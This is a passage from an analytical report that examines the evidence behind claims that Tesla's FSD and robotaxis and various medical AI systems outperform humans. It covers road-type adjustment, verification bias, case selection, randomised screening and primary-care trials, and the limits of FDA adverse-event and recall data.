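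The comparison also depends on road type, because motorways accounted for 63% of FSD miles in the 2025 data but only 46% of miles that people drove by hand in newer Teslas. Goodall had proposed adjusting such statistics for road type and driver age years earlier, when the debate was about Autopilot. Before any adjustment for road type, people driving by hand had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as FSD. If they had driven FSD's miles at their usual collision rate on each road type, they would have had about 753 major collisions. FSD had 382, or 49% fewer, which lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 2.0.

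The remaining gap is large, and FSD did better on all four road types, from 40% better on local roads to 69% better on arterials. The five-second window or lost data could explain the gap only if Tesla had missed nearly as many FSD crashes as it counted.

Drivers' choices are harder to rule out. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that these may influence when people use FSD. Reuters reports that researchers have found motorists often avoid driver-assistance systems in complicated traffic. FSD can also switch off in sun glare, which leaves the person to drive when it is hard to see. Owners who pay for FSD may also be older, richer or more careful than those who don't, or drive in safer places.

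For easier driving conditions to explain the whole gap, FSD's miles would have to be about half as dangerous as hand-driven miles on the same type of road. Differences nearly that large do occur. By Tesla's figures, people driving newer Teslas by hand have 38% to 45% fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than in North America, depending on the road type. So a preference for using FSD in daylight and light traffic could account for a good part of its advantage.

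Koopman wrote in November 2025 that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than driving by hand. The later figures by road type make it less likely that FSD is more dangerous, at least for crashes severe enough to set off an airbag. They do not establish that switching FSD on halves a given driver's risk.

### What Tesla told European regulators

Tesla used its disputed statistics when seeking approval in Europe, according to letters and emails obtained by Reuters (*Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, 2026). In November 2024 Tesla sent the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, a link to its safety report and claimed that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". RDW approved FSD in April 2026. Soon afterwards a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish regulators a presentation claiming that cars using FSD travel more than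 seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver.

Tesla also said in the presentation that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries. For these estimates, it assumed that FSD-equipped Teslas replaced every American vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles, and were at least seven times safer than the vehicles they replaced. The 32,000 lives would be about four fifths of all American road deaths in 2024, but Tesla has published no comparison of fatal crashes.

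It is unclear how much the statistics influenced anyone. RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and runs its own tests, but did not say whether it had assessed Tesla's American figures. Swedish officials said they look beyond headline numbers. A Greek regulator did cite data from across the Atlantic showing a very significant drop in accidents, though the ministry would not say whether the data came from Tesla. When Norwegian drivers quoted Tesla's report to their road authority, Stein-Helge Mundal of the authority replied that the company's "self-produced" figures were hard to match with official statistics.

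Alvarez (2026), in *No, Reuters, Tesla FSD Supervised's safety is not "misleading"*, objects that RDW approved FSD only after more than 18 months of its own testing. That is a fair defence of the Dutch decision, but it does not make the statistics sent to Sweden any sounder.

*Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by August 24, 2026, about 70,000 customers in five European countries had driven 102 million km with FSD and had 12 collisions. Manually driven Teslas had 627 collisions in 1,296 million km, a rate 4.1 times as high. Adjusting for FSD's larger share of motorway driving reduces this ratio to about 3.4. With only 12 FSD collisions, chance alone leaves a range from about 1.9 to 6.5, and the owners still chose when to switch FSD on. In July, after 65 million km with FSD, Tesla's unadjusted ratio was 5.2.

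Tesla also tells regulators that its test drivers covered 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision due to FSD's performance. At the hand-driven rate in the customer data, people would average 0.6 collisions of any cause over that distance, so most ordinary drivers would also finish without one.

### Tesla's robotaxis and the opposite error

In February 2026, Gioino reported in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000 miles. That rate is about four times the article's first human baseline, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and more than eight times its second, one crash per 500,000 miles.

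The 14 crashes came from federal reports, which include contacts too gentle to meet Tesla's definition of a minor collision. In two of the five newest, the car reversed into fixed objects at 1 and 2 mph, too slowly to reach the 5 mph change in speed that the definition requires. Two others were a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stationary and one with a heavy lorry while the Tesla was moving at 4 mph. These might have met the threshold if the other vehicle was moving fast enough. The fifth, in which the Tesla drove into a fixed object at 17 mph, probably met it. If one to three of every five crashes qualify, about three to eight of the 14 would count, compared with three or four expected for human drivers.

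The 229,000-mile figure, which Gioino describes as the average for Americans driving Teslas, is much closer to the estimate that Tesla's method produces for all American drivers. Newer Teslas driven by hand have a minor collision only about every 650,000 miles. The fourfold claim therefore depends on the same invented minor-collision rate that makes FSD look good.

The eightfold claim has a different fault, which is that its baseline is close to the American rate for crashes rather than for crashed vehicles. At the rate for crashed vehicles, 3.3 per million miles, people would have about 2.6 police-reported crashes in 800,000 miles. The insurance institute's researchers found that 22% of other companies' crashes were worth reporting to the police. At that share, about three of Tesla's 14 crashes would qualify. The share is probably higher now, because companies no longer have to report most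 minor hits by other drivers. Even if half of Tesla's crashes qualified, its rate would be 2.7 times the human rate instead of eight times.

The mileage is also uncertain. The estimate extrapolates from a figure of about 700,000 paid miles through November. If that figure leaves out trips without a passenger, the cars drove farther and crashed less often per mile than Gioino calculated. But a safety monitor was in the car in these crashes, and monitors may have prevented others. The first 14 crashes therefore cannot show whether the software drives better or worse than people.

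Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. By the end of September, its driverless cars had crashed 24 times in nearly 2 million miles, according to Motorhead, or about once every 83,000 miles. There were three crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. The cars may have become less safe, but a growing fleet will have more crashes, and counts this small vary by chance.

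People still sometimes drive Tesla's robotaxis remotely. Motorhead found five crashes, three of them since January, in which a remote employee was driving. In two of the crash reports, Tesla did not mark the remote operator in the relevant field, so an analyst who used only the standard fields would have attributed those crashes to the software.

Injuries would be a better basis for comparison than light contacts. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that injured somebody. At the human rate Waymo uses for its cities, human drivers would have had about seven injury crashes in 2 million miles, though Austin's roads may be safer. One against seven looks promising for Tesla, but a second injury crash would make the difference statistically inconclusive. Tesla has already had to change its report of a July 2025 robotaxi crash from property damage only to an injury that needed hospital treatment.

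## Medical AI and clinicians tested on past cases

Many claims that medical AI outperforms doctors come from tests on past cases. Researchers give an AI system and a group of clinicians the same stored scans or case histories, then compare their answers with the known diagnosis. Language models have beaten doctors in several prominent tests, sometimes by a wide margin. Part of the margin comes from choosing cases that doctors find unusually hard and from making doctors work without their normal resources. The tests also tend to record missed diagnoses better than needless investigations. In cancer screening, gaps in the record can instead make a better AI look worse than the doctors.

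### How the scoring works

The reference standard is the test or judgement that researchers treat as the truth. For a suspected tumour, it is usually a biopsy. For a patient who never had a biopsy, it may be a follow-up period of a year or more without a cancer diagnosis. Some studies use the opinion of an expert panel, so they record an error for the AI when it is right and the panel is wrong.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader clears. In this invented test, the AI and the doctors read the same 200 scans, half of which show cancer.

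| Result | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 20 |
| Cancer-free patients cleared, out of 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Cancer-free patients flagged | 10 | 5 |

The AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, against 80% and 95% for the doctors. The AI classifies 180 scans correctly and the doctors 175, so a headline calling the AI more accurate would be fair.

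Now suppose both read scans from 10,000 people in a screening programme, of whom 100 have cancer. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the AI misses 10 cancers and raises 990 false alarms, while the doctors miss 20 and raise 495. The doctors are now right more often, about 9,485 people compared with the AI's 9,000. Researchers include a high share of disease cases in test sets because doctors would otherwise have to read thousands of normal scans to see a handful of cancers. But this makes false alarms look rare, which favours whichever side flags patients more readily. Anyone choosing between the two has to decide whether finding 10 more cancers is worth calling back 495 more people who don't have the disease, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show that trade-off.

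### Choosing the cases and equipping the doctors

Medical journals publish cases that are rare, instructive or hard to solve. A test built from them therefore contains many illnesses that doctors tend to get wrong and few of the ordinary complaints they handle well. Nobody selects cases for being hard for the AI, so the test favours the AI, just as testing a driverless car only at junctions where people often crash would favour the car.

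Doctors also make mistakes in tests that they would not make at work, because in a clinic they can read the patient's history, look at earlier scans, consult a textbook or ask a colleague. Banning reference works for both sides doesn't make the test equal, because a language model has already learned from a huge amount of medical text.

### Cancers that nobody checks

Verification bias arises when only some patients, usually those already flagged, get the test that shows whether they have the disease. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 people screened have cancer. The AI and the doctors both flag 60 of the cancers, the AI alone flags 20, the doctors alone flag 10, and neither flags the other 10. The AI's true sensitivity is 80% and the doctors' is 70%, but the recorded figures depend on which patients get a biopsy.

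| Who has a biopsy | Cancers on record | AI's sensitivity | Doctors' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 80% | 70% |
| Anyone flagged by the AI or the doctors | 90 | 89% | 78% |
| Only people flagged by the doctors | 70 | 86% | 100% |

Tests on stored scans can easily end up in the last row, because doctors ordered the biopsies before anyone ran the AI. The 20 cancers that only the AI flagged have no biopsy to confirm them, so they count as its false alarms. The doctors score 100% on sensitivity because a cancer enters the record only if they found it, so the AI looks worse even though it is the better reader. Its specificity hardly suffers. If it also flagged 500 people without cancer, its recorded false alarms would rise only from 500 to 520.

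Neither record includes the 10 cancers that both sides missed, even in the middle row. Leaving them out makes both sides look better than they were and exaggerates the relative lead of whichever side missed fewer. The AI missed 20 cancers and the doctors missed 30, so the AI missed two thirds as many. Without the shared misses, the recorded totals are 10 and 20, so the AI appears to have missed only half as many.

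Long follow-up finds some of these cancers when they cause symptoms or appear at the next screening. It misses tumours that never grow enough to be noticed, and a tumour found two years later may not have been visible on the original scan. Randomised screening trials can reduce the bias by following up the AI's flags with further tests. Selective labels cause a similar problem in the courts.

### OpenAI's o1 and two hospital doctors

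*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 model on 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) read each patient's record as it stood at three points and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians graded the lists. The table shows how often the lists from the model and each physician included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

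| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, nine more than the better of the two doctors. By admission, its lead over that doctor had fallen to two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

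The graders did not know which lists came from the model, and when asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. But they gave the same grade only 54% of the time, so whether a diagnosis counted as "very close" depended a lot on the grader's opinion.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the methods more fully. The researchers sampled only patients admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care, so the sample includes nobody whom the emergency doctors sent home. The results therefore can't show how often o1 would suspect a serious illness in someone with a minor one. Both comparison doctors specialised in internal medicine, which suits them to admitted patients but perhaps less well to triage, where o1's lead was largest. An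 emergency physician might have done better at that stage.

The graders had also decided each patient's final diagnosis, after reading the whole medical record and any follow-up visits. Those records contain results only for tests the treating doctors ordered. If o1 suggested a condition that nobody had tested for, it would probably get no credit, even if it was right. The same was true of the two comparison doctors, so this form of verification bias affects all the scores and does not necessarily favour either side.

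The model also relied on other doctors' work. By the time of admission, the record it read included the emergency doctor's reasoning and the admitting team's assessment and plan. The comparison doctors saw the same notes, which keeps the test fair. But o1 scored 81.6% when giving a second opinion, after other people had examined the patient, ordered tests and written down what they thought was wrong. That score is weak evidence of how o1 would do with a patient whom no doctor had seen.

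Brodeur and colleagues also ran five experiments on written cases. They report in their abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all their experiments, but their detailed results are more mixed. On five cases about how to manage a patient, an early version of o1 had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. On six diagnostic cases, its median was 97% against 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model also did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which may matter more to patients than overall accuracy. The doctors' scores in these three comparisons came from earlier studies.

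The 2024 version claimed "superhuman" performance in its title and for every experiment. The researchers dropped the word from the version in *Science*, where they also acknowledge that the study covered only text, while doctors look at patients and hear how distressed they are. They add that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgently to treat someone and whether to admit them before they have a diagnosis. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and ask for trials with current patients.

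### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

Most written tests present all the facts at once. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft instead turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The AI or doctor starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a single diagnosis. One language model has the case file and reveals a finding only on request. If the AI or doctor orders a test that the patient never had, the same model makes up a plausible result. Another language model grades the final diagnosis.

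Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who objects to expensive tests. It diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly at an estimated cost of about $2,400 each. A costlier version reached 85.5%. The 21 generalists it was compared with, from the United States and Britain, averaged 19.9% at about $2,960 a case. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft told the public its tool was four times as accurate as physicians.

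The researchers told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. This was reasonable, because a doctor could have found the original cases online. But doctors look things up at work, so the ban probably added to their failures.

A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, included doctors who could use textbooks and web searches. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), 박's report for the Korean news site iNews24, gives their accuracy as 36%, compared with 22% for doctors without references and 83% for the system. The system's advantage in accuracy falls from nearly fourfold to 2.3-fold when doctors can use references. By the time this version was published, Microsoft's researchers were claiming "more than twice as accurate", according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’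 like a doctor* (2026).

The change is much smaller when counted in failures. The system failed on 17% of the cases, the doctors without references on 78%, and the doctors with them on 64%. Its failure rate was therefore 22% of the doctors' when they had no references and 27% in the fairer comparison, when they did. The ban on reference works exaggerated Microsoft's result but does not explain most of it.

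The choice of cases and doctors probably explains more. Of the 21 doctors in the 2025 study, 17 worked in primary care, where they would normally refer such patients to a specialist. According to 박, the technology site TechCrunch made the same objection to the 2026 comparison, since specialists or teams handle cases this hard in a hospital. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The best individual in their study scored 41%, and they say nobody should expect a single doctor to master the full range of these cases.

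The system's lead was smaller on less unusual cases. 박 reports that it was 80% accurate on cases from American emergency departments, compared with 47% for physicians. It failed 38% as often as the physicians on these cases, and 27% as often on the journal cases.

The 2025 test included no healthy people or patients with harmless conditions, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. A system that diagnosed a rare disease in everyone would have faced no penalty beyond the cost of its tests. The researchers counted the dollar cost of each test but not the pain, delay or risk it would cause. The same diagnosis received the same accuracy score whether it was reached through a blood test or a surgical biopsy.

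Other parts of the design are stronger. The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the headline figures for the AI cover all 304, but this mismatch did not help Microsoft because AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the system probably had not memorised the answers. Microsoft's in-house physicians checked 112 of the automated marks and disagreed with five, usually because they thought the marking was too strict.

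Microsoft announced the 2026 results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Fox News cautioned that the research took place in a simulation (*Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026), and EconoTimes reported that it did not establish what would happen to patients (*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).

### Counting harmful advice and omissions together

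In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the harm that a plan of care could do. They took 100 cases from written consultations in which primary care doctors asked Stanford specialists for advice, and changed details to conceal the patients' identities. For each case, three physicians rated dozens of possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as a harm of commission. An error counts as more severe the further the rating is from the middle of the scale.

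In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had suffered a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a strong answer, recommending that the next dose be cancelled and that she see an allergy specialist urgently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a weaker one, recommending a slower infusion after drugs to limit the reaction. A test that asked only for a diagnosis could have given both answers full marks.

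Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four AI tools made for clinicians. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a benchmark that counted only dangerous advice would have missed most of them. These figures are judgements about what could happen, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates of injury in real practice.

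*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models. Their average scores for harm by omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while none scored above 0.61 for harm by commission. The exact scores should be read with some caution, because Anthropic's Opus was both the grader and the model with the lowest omission score.

To compare doctors with the models, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 American generalists. Each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The researchers graded these plans with the same ratings and software they used for the models' answers. Their main score rises when a plan includes the right actions and falls when it includes harmful ones, and a severe error weighs 24 times as much as a mild one. Doctors scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than the leading models working alone.

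Three features of the design may favour the models. Every case came from a generalist seeking a specialist's help, so the set leaves out patients whom generalists treat confidently. Eight language models drew up the list of possible actions, so a good idea that occurred only to a doctor might earn no credit. The grading software also tended to treat an action as missing if the writer only implied it. This may favour the models because they can write out every routine follow-up in seconds, while a busy doctor may not write down the obvious ones.

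The researchers tried to address this last problem. They gave doctors and models nearly identical instructions to be complete, and found that a penalty for long answers barely changed the ranking of the models. But the penalty test compares models only with one another, so it can't show how much brevity lowered the doctors' scores. The ratings also left out financial cost and strain on the health service. A needless scan counted fully against a plan only if the raters thought it would do the patient more harm than good.

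AI grading can itself be unreliable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a proposal for using several models as a jury, cites research in which different AI judges scoring the same answers agreed barely more than they would by chance. NOHARM's software only checks whether a plan contains each action on a list that physicians have already rated. On 1,410 such checks, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its results therefore deserve more trust than scores from a model that rates an answer's safety directly, although the physicians' ratings could still be wrong.

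### How far the tests have improved

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 studies, published between 2010 and 2019, that compared AI with expert clinicians on medical images. According to Fierce Healthcare, more than two thirds of the studies had design problems that raised the risk of bias, and their abstracts tended to overstate the results. The review found that few studies followed patients forward in time, most did not share their data and code, and the groups of clinicians were often small.

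The best recent studies improve on earlier ones. Brodeur and colleagues say that most earlier studies of language models in diagnosis and treatment had no human baseline. In their own study of o1, they hid the source of each answer from the graders. Microsoft kept 56 cases away from its developers, and Wu and colleagues, in NOHARM, tested 101 doctors and released their code with a sample of the cases. Yet all three studies use past cases, and the emergency comparison in the o1 study included only two doctors. The studies are also not fully independent of one another, because Eric Horvitz of Microsoft worked on both the o1 study and Microsoft's, and Adam Rodman is a senior author of both the o1 study and NOHARM.

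Some people already use such results to argue for care without doctors. In September 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla published a review of hundreds of studies in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. They concluded that AI alone would probably do better at the thinking parts of medicine than doctors with or without AI, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report. John Whyte, who heads the association, objected that some of the studies were simulations and others contradicted the conclusion. The association represents doctors and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection about simulations applies to Microsoft's study.

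Emanuel and Khosla also argue that adding a doctor makes the AI's work worse. NOHARM offers some support, since doctors with AI scored below the leading models alone. But its transcripts show that the doctors often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, which was the main reason they lost marks. They had also thought of useful things that the model had not. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or the advice GPT-5.4 gave them.

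## Trials of medical AI and reports of harm from its use

Randomised trials can show what happens to patients once a clinic starts using an AI system, which tests on past cases can't. Researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to groups with or without the AI, then look for failures in the same way in both groups. In the largest trial of AI in cancer screening, Swedish radiologists using AI found more breast cancers with far less reading and no detectable rise in missed cancers. Reporting systems also collect evidence from practice, but only when somebody notices a failure, suspects the device and files a report. American regulators have received few reports of harm from medical AI, but so many failures go unreported that the low number is weak evidence of safety.

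### The Swedish breast screening trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish trial, called MASAI, tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that 106,106 women came for screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, and 172 opted out. A computer randomly assigned the others to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not.

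A commercial AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to look at the software's marks on suspicious spots only after reading the image themselves.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
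|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings, but raised seven more false alarms. The software failed to analyse 342 mammograms, which then went through standard reading. Hernström and colleagues still counted those women in the AI group, so the result accounts for the software failures a hospital would face.

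### Cancers that appear between screenings

The last row of the table counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports them as the trial's main outcome.

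Interval cancers are a fair way to compare misses because they are found through ordinary medical care, however the radiologists read the mammogram. In tests on stored scans, a cancer that no doctor flagged can go unrecorded, a problem called verification bias. In the trial, a missed cancer is still recorded if it grows enough to be found during the follow-up period, which is about equally likely in both groups.

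Some interval cancers are new tumours that nobody could have seen at screening. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sort them into missed cancers, minimal signs and true negatives. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers at the previous screening. New tumours should be about as common in both groups, so they don't favour either, but they make any difference between the groups proportionally smaller. If a quarter of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group were visible at screening, about 70 would have occurred even with a perfect reader.

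The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI therefore passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The announcement that ecancer published says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, which is too strong. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

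Dilution also makes the 20% limit looser than it sounds. If 23 of the 93 interval cancers were visible misses, an 18% rise in the total made up entirely of such misses would increase them from 23 to about 40. That is unlikely, because radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the interval cancers alone do not rule it out.

Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. They divided the number of cancers found at screening by the total found at or between screenings, which was 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group has 65 more on record. Chance may account for part of this. Some of the extra cancers are probably ones that AI helped to find early, while similar cancers in the standard group will be found later.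 Others may be tumours that would never have caused illness, in which case finding them led to needless treatment.

The types of cancer found give mixed evidence. Radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, in the AI group and six in the standard group. They found three of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts in each group. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. The next round of screening should help to show whether AI mainly found cancers sooner. If it did, radiologists should find fewer new ones in the AI group.

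### What the radiologists contributed

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the trial tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone. The radiologists often disagreed with the software. The AI gave 3,800 mammograms its highest score, 10, but the radiologists recalled only 1,110 women. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have sent more than three times as many for further tests. Even among the 655 mammograms that the AI rated as extra-high risk, the radiologists recalled only 39% of the women.

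A stricter threshold would have produced fewer recalls, but nobody tested how many cancers it would have missed. The count of 82 interval cancers doesn't show how many the AI would have missed on its own, because a radiologist also read the low-scoring mammograms and could catch cancers there. The clinics also recalled 169 women in the AI group because of symptoms they had reported, and software that analyzes only images would not have that information.

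Jessie Gommers, first author on the paper reporting the final results, said in the announcement republished by ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". It does not support replacing the only remaining reader, but the AI did replace the second reader for more than nine in ten mammograms. A programme that adopted the method would therefore need fewer hours of radiologists' time. A hospital that already uses one reader would not make this saving, because it has no second reading to drop. The trial therefore gives only limited support to the claim by New York's hospital chief that AI could replace a great many radiologists.

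The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A hospital with different equipment can't assume it would get the same result.

### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, in everyday primary care. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. The tool reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge the warning but can then ignore it.

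*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly chose which clinicians got the AI tool. 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing whether the clinician had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The absolute reductions imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool, and a treatment error in about 55%.

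The same raters scored both groups on the same scale, but AI Consult also changed the notes they read, because it warns clinicians when their notes are incomplete. If a clinician asks a child's mother about fever but forgets to write down the answer, a rater may count that as an error in history-taking. If the tool prompts the clinician to write it down, the error disappears, although the child gets the same care. Errors in history-taking fell by 32%, twice as much as errors in diagnosis. Fuller notes could also make the tool look worse by giving raters more to criticise, so the size of this bias is unknown. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

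In follow-up calls, which did not depend on clinicians' notes, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

A second randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. ReachMD reports a rate of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet according to epocrates, reviewers again found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans with AI, without knowing which clinicians had used it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical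 support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

The trial recorded only about 100 treatment failures in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. But the two Penda studies together suggest that most errors physicians find in notes do not lead to treatment failure within two weeks. Raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits in the first study, while treatment failed for only about one patient in 50 in the second. Many common illnesses clear up even after a poor prescription. A tool can therefore greatly reduce recorded errors without measurably changing patients' health over two weeks.

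*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a design that relies less on notes. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then assessed the plans without knowing which had AI assistance. The physician could therefore spot symptoms that the health worker never wrote down. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions, and the results did not depend on the quality of anyone's notes.

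### What reaches the American device database

Outside trials, the main American record of harm from medical AI is MAUDE, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of reports about medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, and individual health professionals may choose to. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again.

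A wrong reading by an AI often isn't a malfunction in this sense. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of software that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong, but nobody could tell from a single case.

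Even a plain miss by the software may never reach the database. Suppose software clears a scan that shows a small tumour, and the radiologist agrees and signs the report. When another doctor finds the tumour a year later, the hospital's records show that the radiologist missed it. Unless someone checks what the software displayed, nobody has a reason to report the device. The radiologist may get the blame, as can happen to pilots using autopilots.

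Babic and colleagues matched 943 reports, from 2010 to 2023, to a set of 823 AI devices. Two types of product, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. (Babic and colleagues also say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their breakdown the four most-reported types of product account for only 82%.) Neither product analyses scans, although radiology accounts for 77% of AI devices on the FDA's list. This is probably because people can often check a glucose reading or a microbe's identity with another test, whereas a missed tumour may stay hidden for years. As Babic and colleagues point out, the makers of the two products may also be unusually diligent about reporting.

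The database can also make a device look worse than it is. It lists two deaths, but both reports indicate that the device was not responsible. In another case, software for analysing blood flow to the heart gave a patient a false negative result. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Whether to count that case depends on whether a hospital is judging the software or the whole service, as with the remote drivers of robotaxis.

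The reports are too incomplete to answer many such questions. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, 32% lack its date, and 73% do not state whether a health professional made the report. The database also doesn't record how often each device was used, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

### Recalls and missing clinical tests

A recall is a stronger sign of trouble than a single report, because the manufacturer or the regulator has decided that a device needs correction or removal. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled. Those devices had 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Seventy-nine of the recalls (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for all devices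 cleared by the same route. However, many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, and this would raise the share of early ones.

Nearly all the devices reached the market by a route that does not require manufacturers to test them on patients first. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had nearly three times the odds of a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Their products may also be more widely used, which would give people more chances to find a fault.

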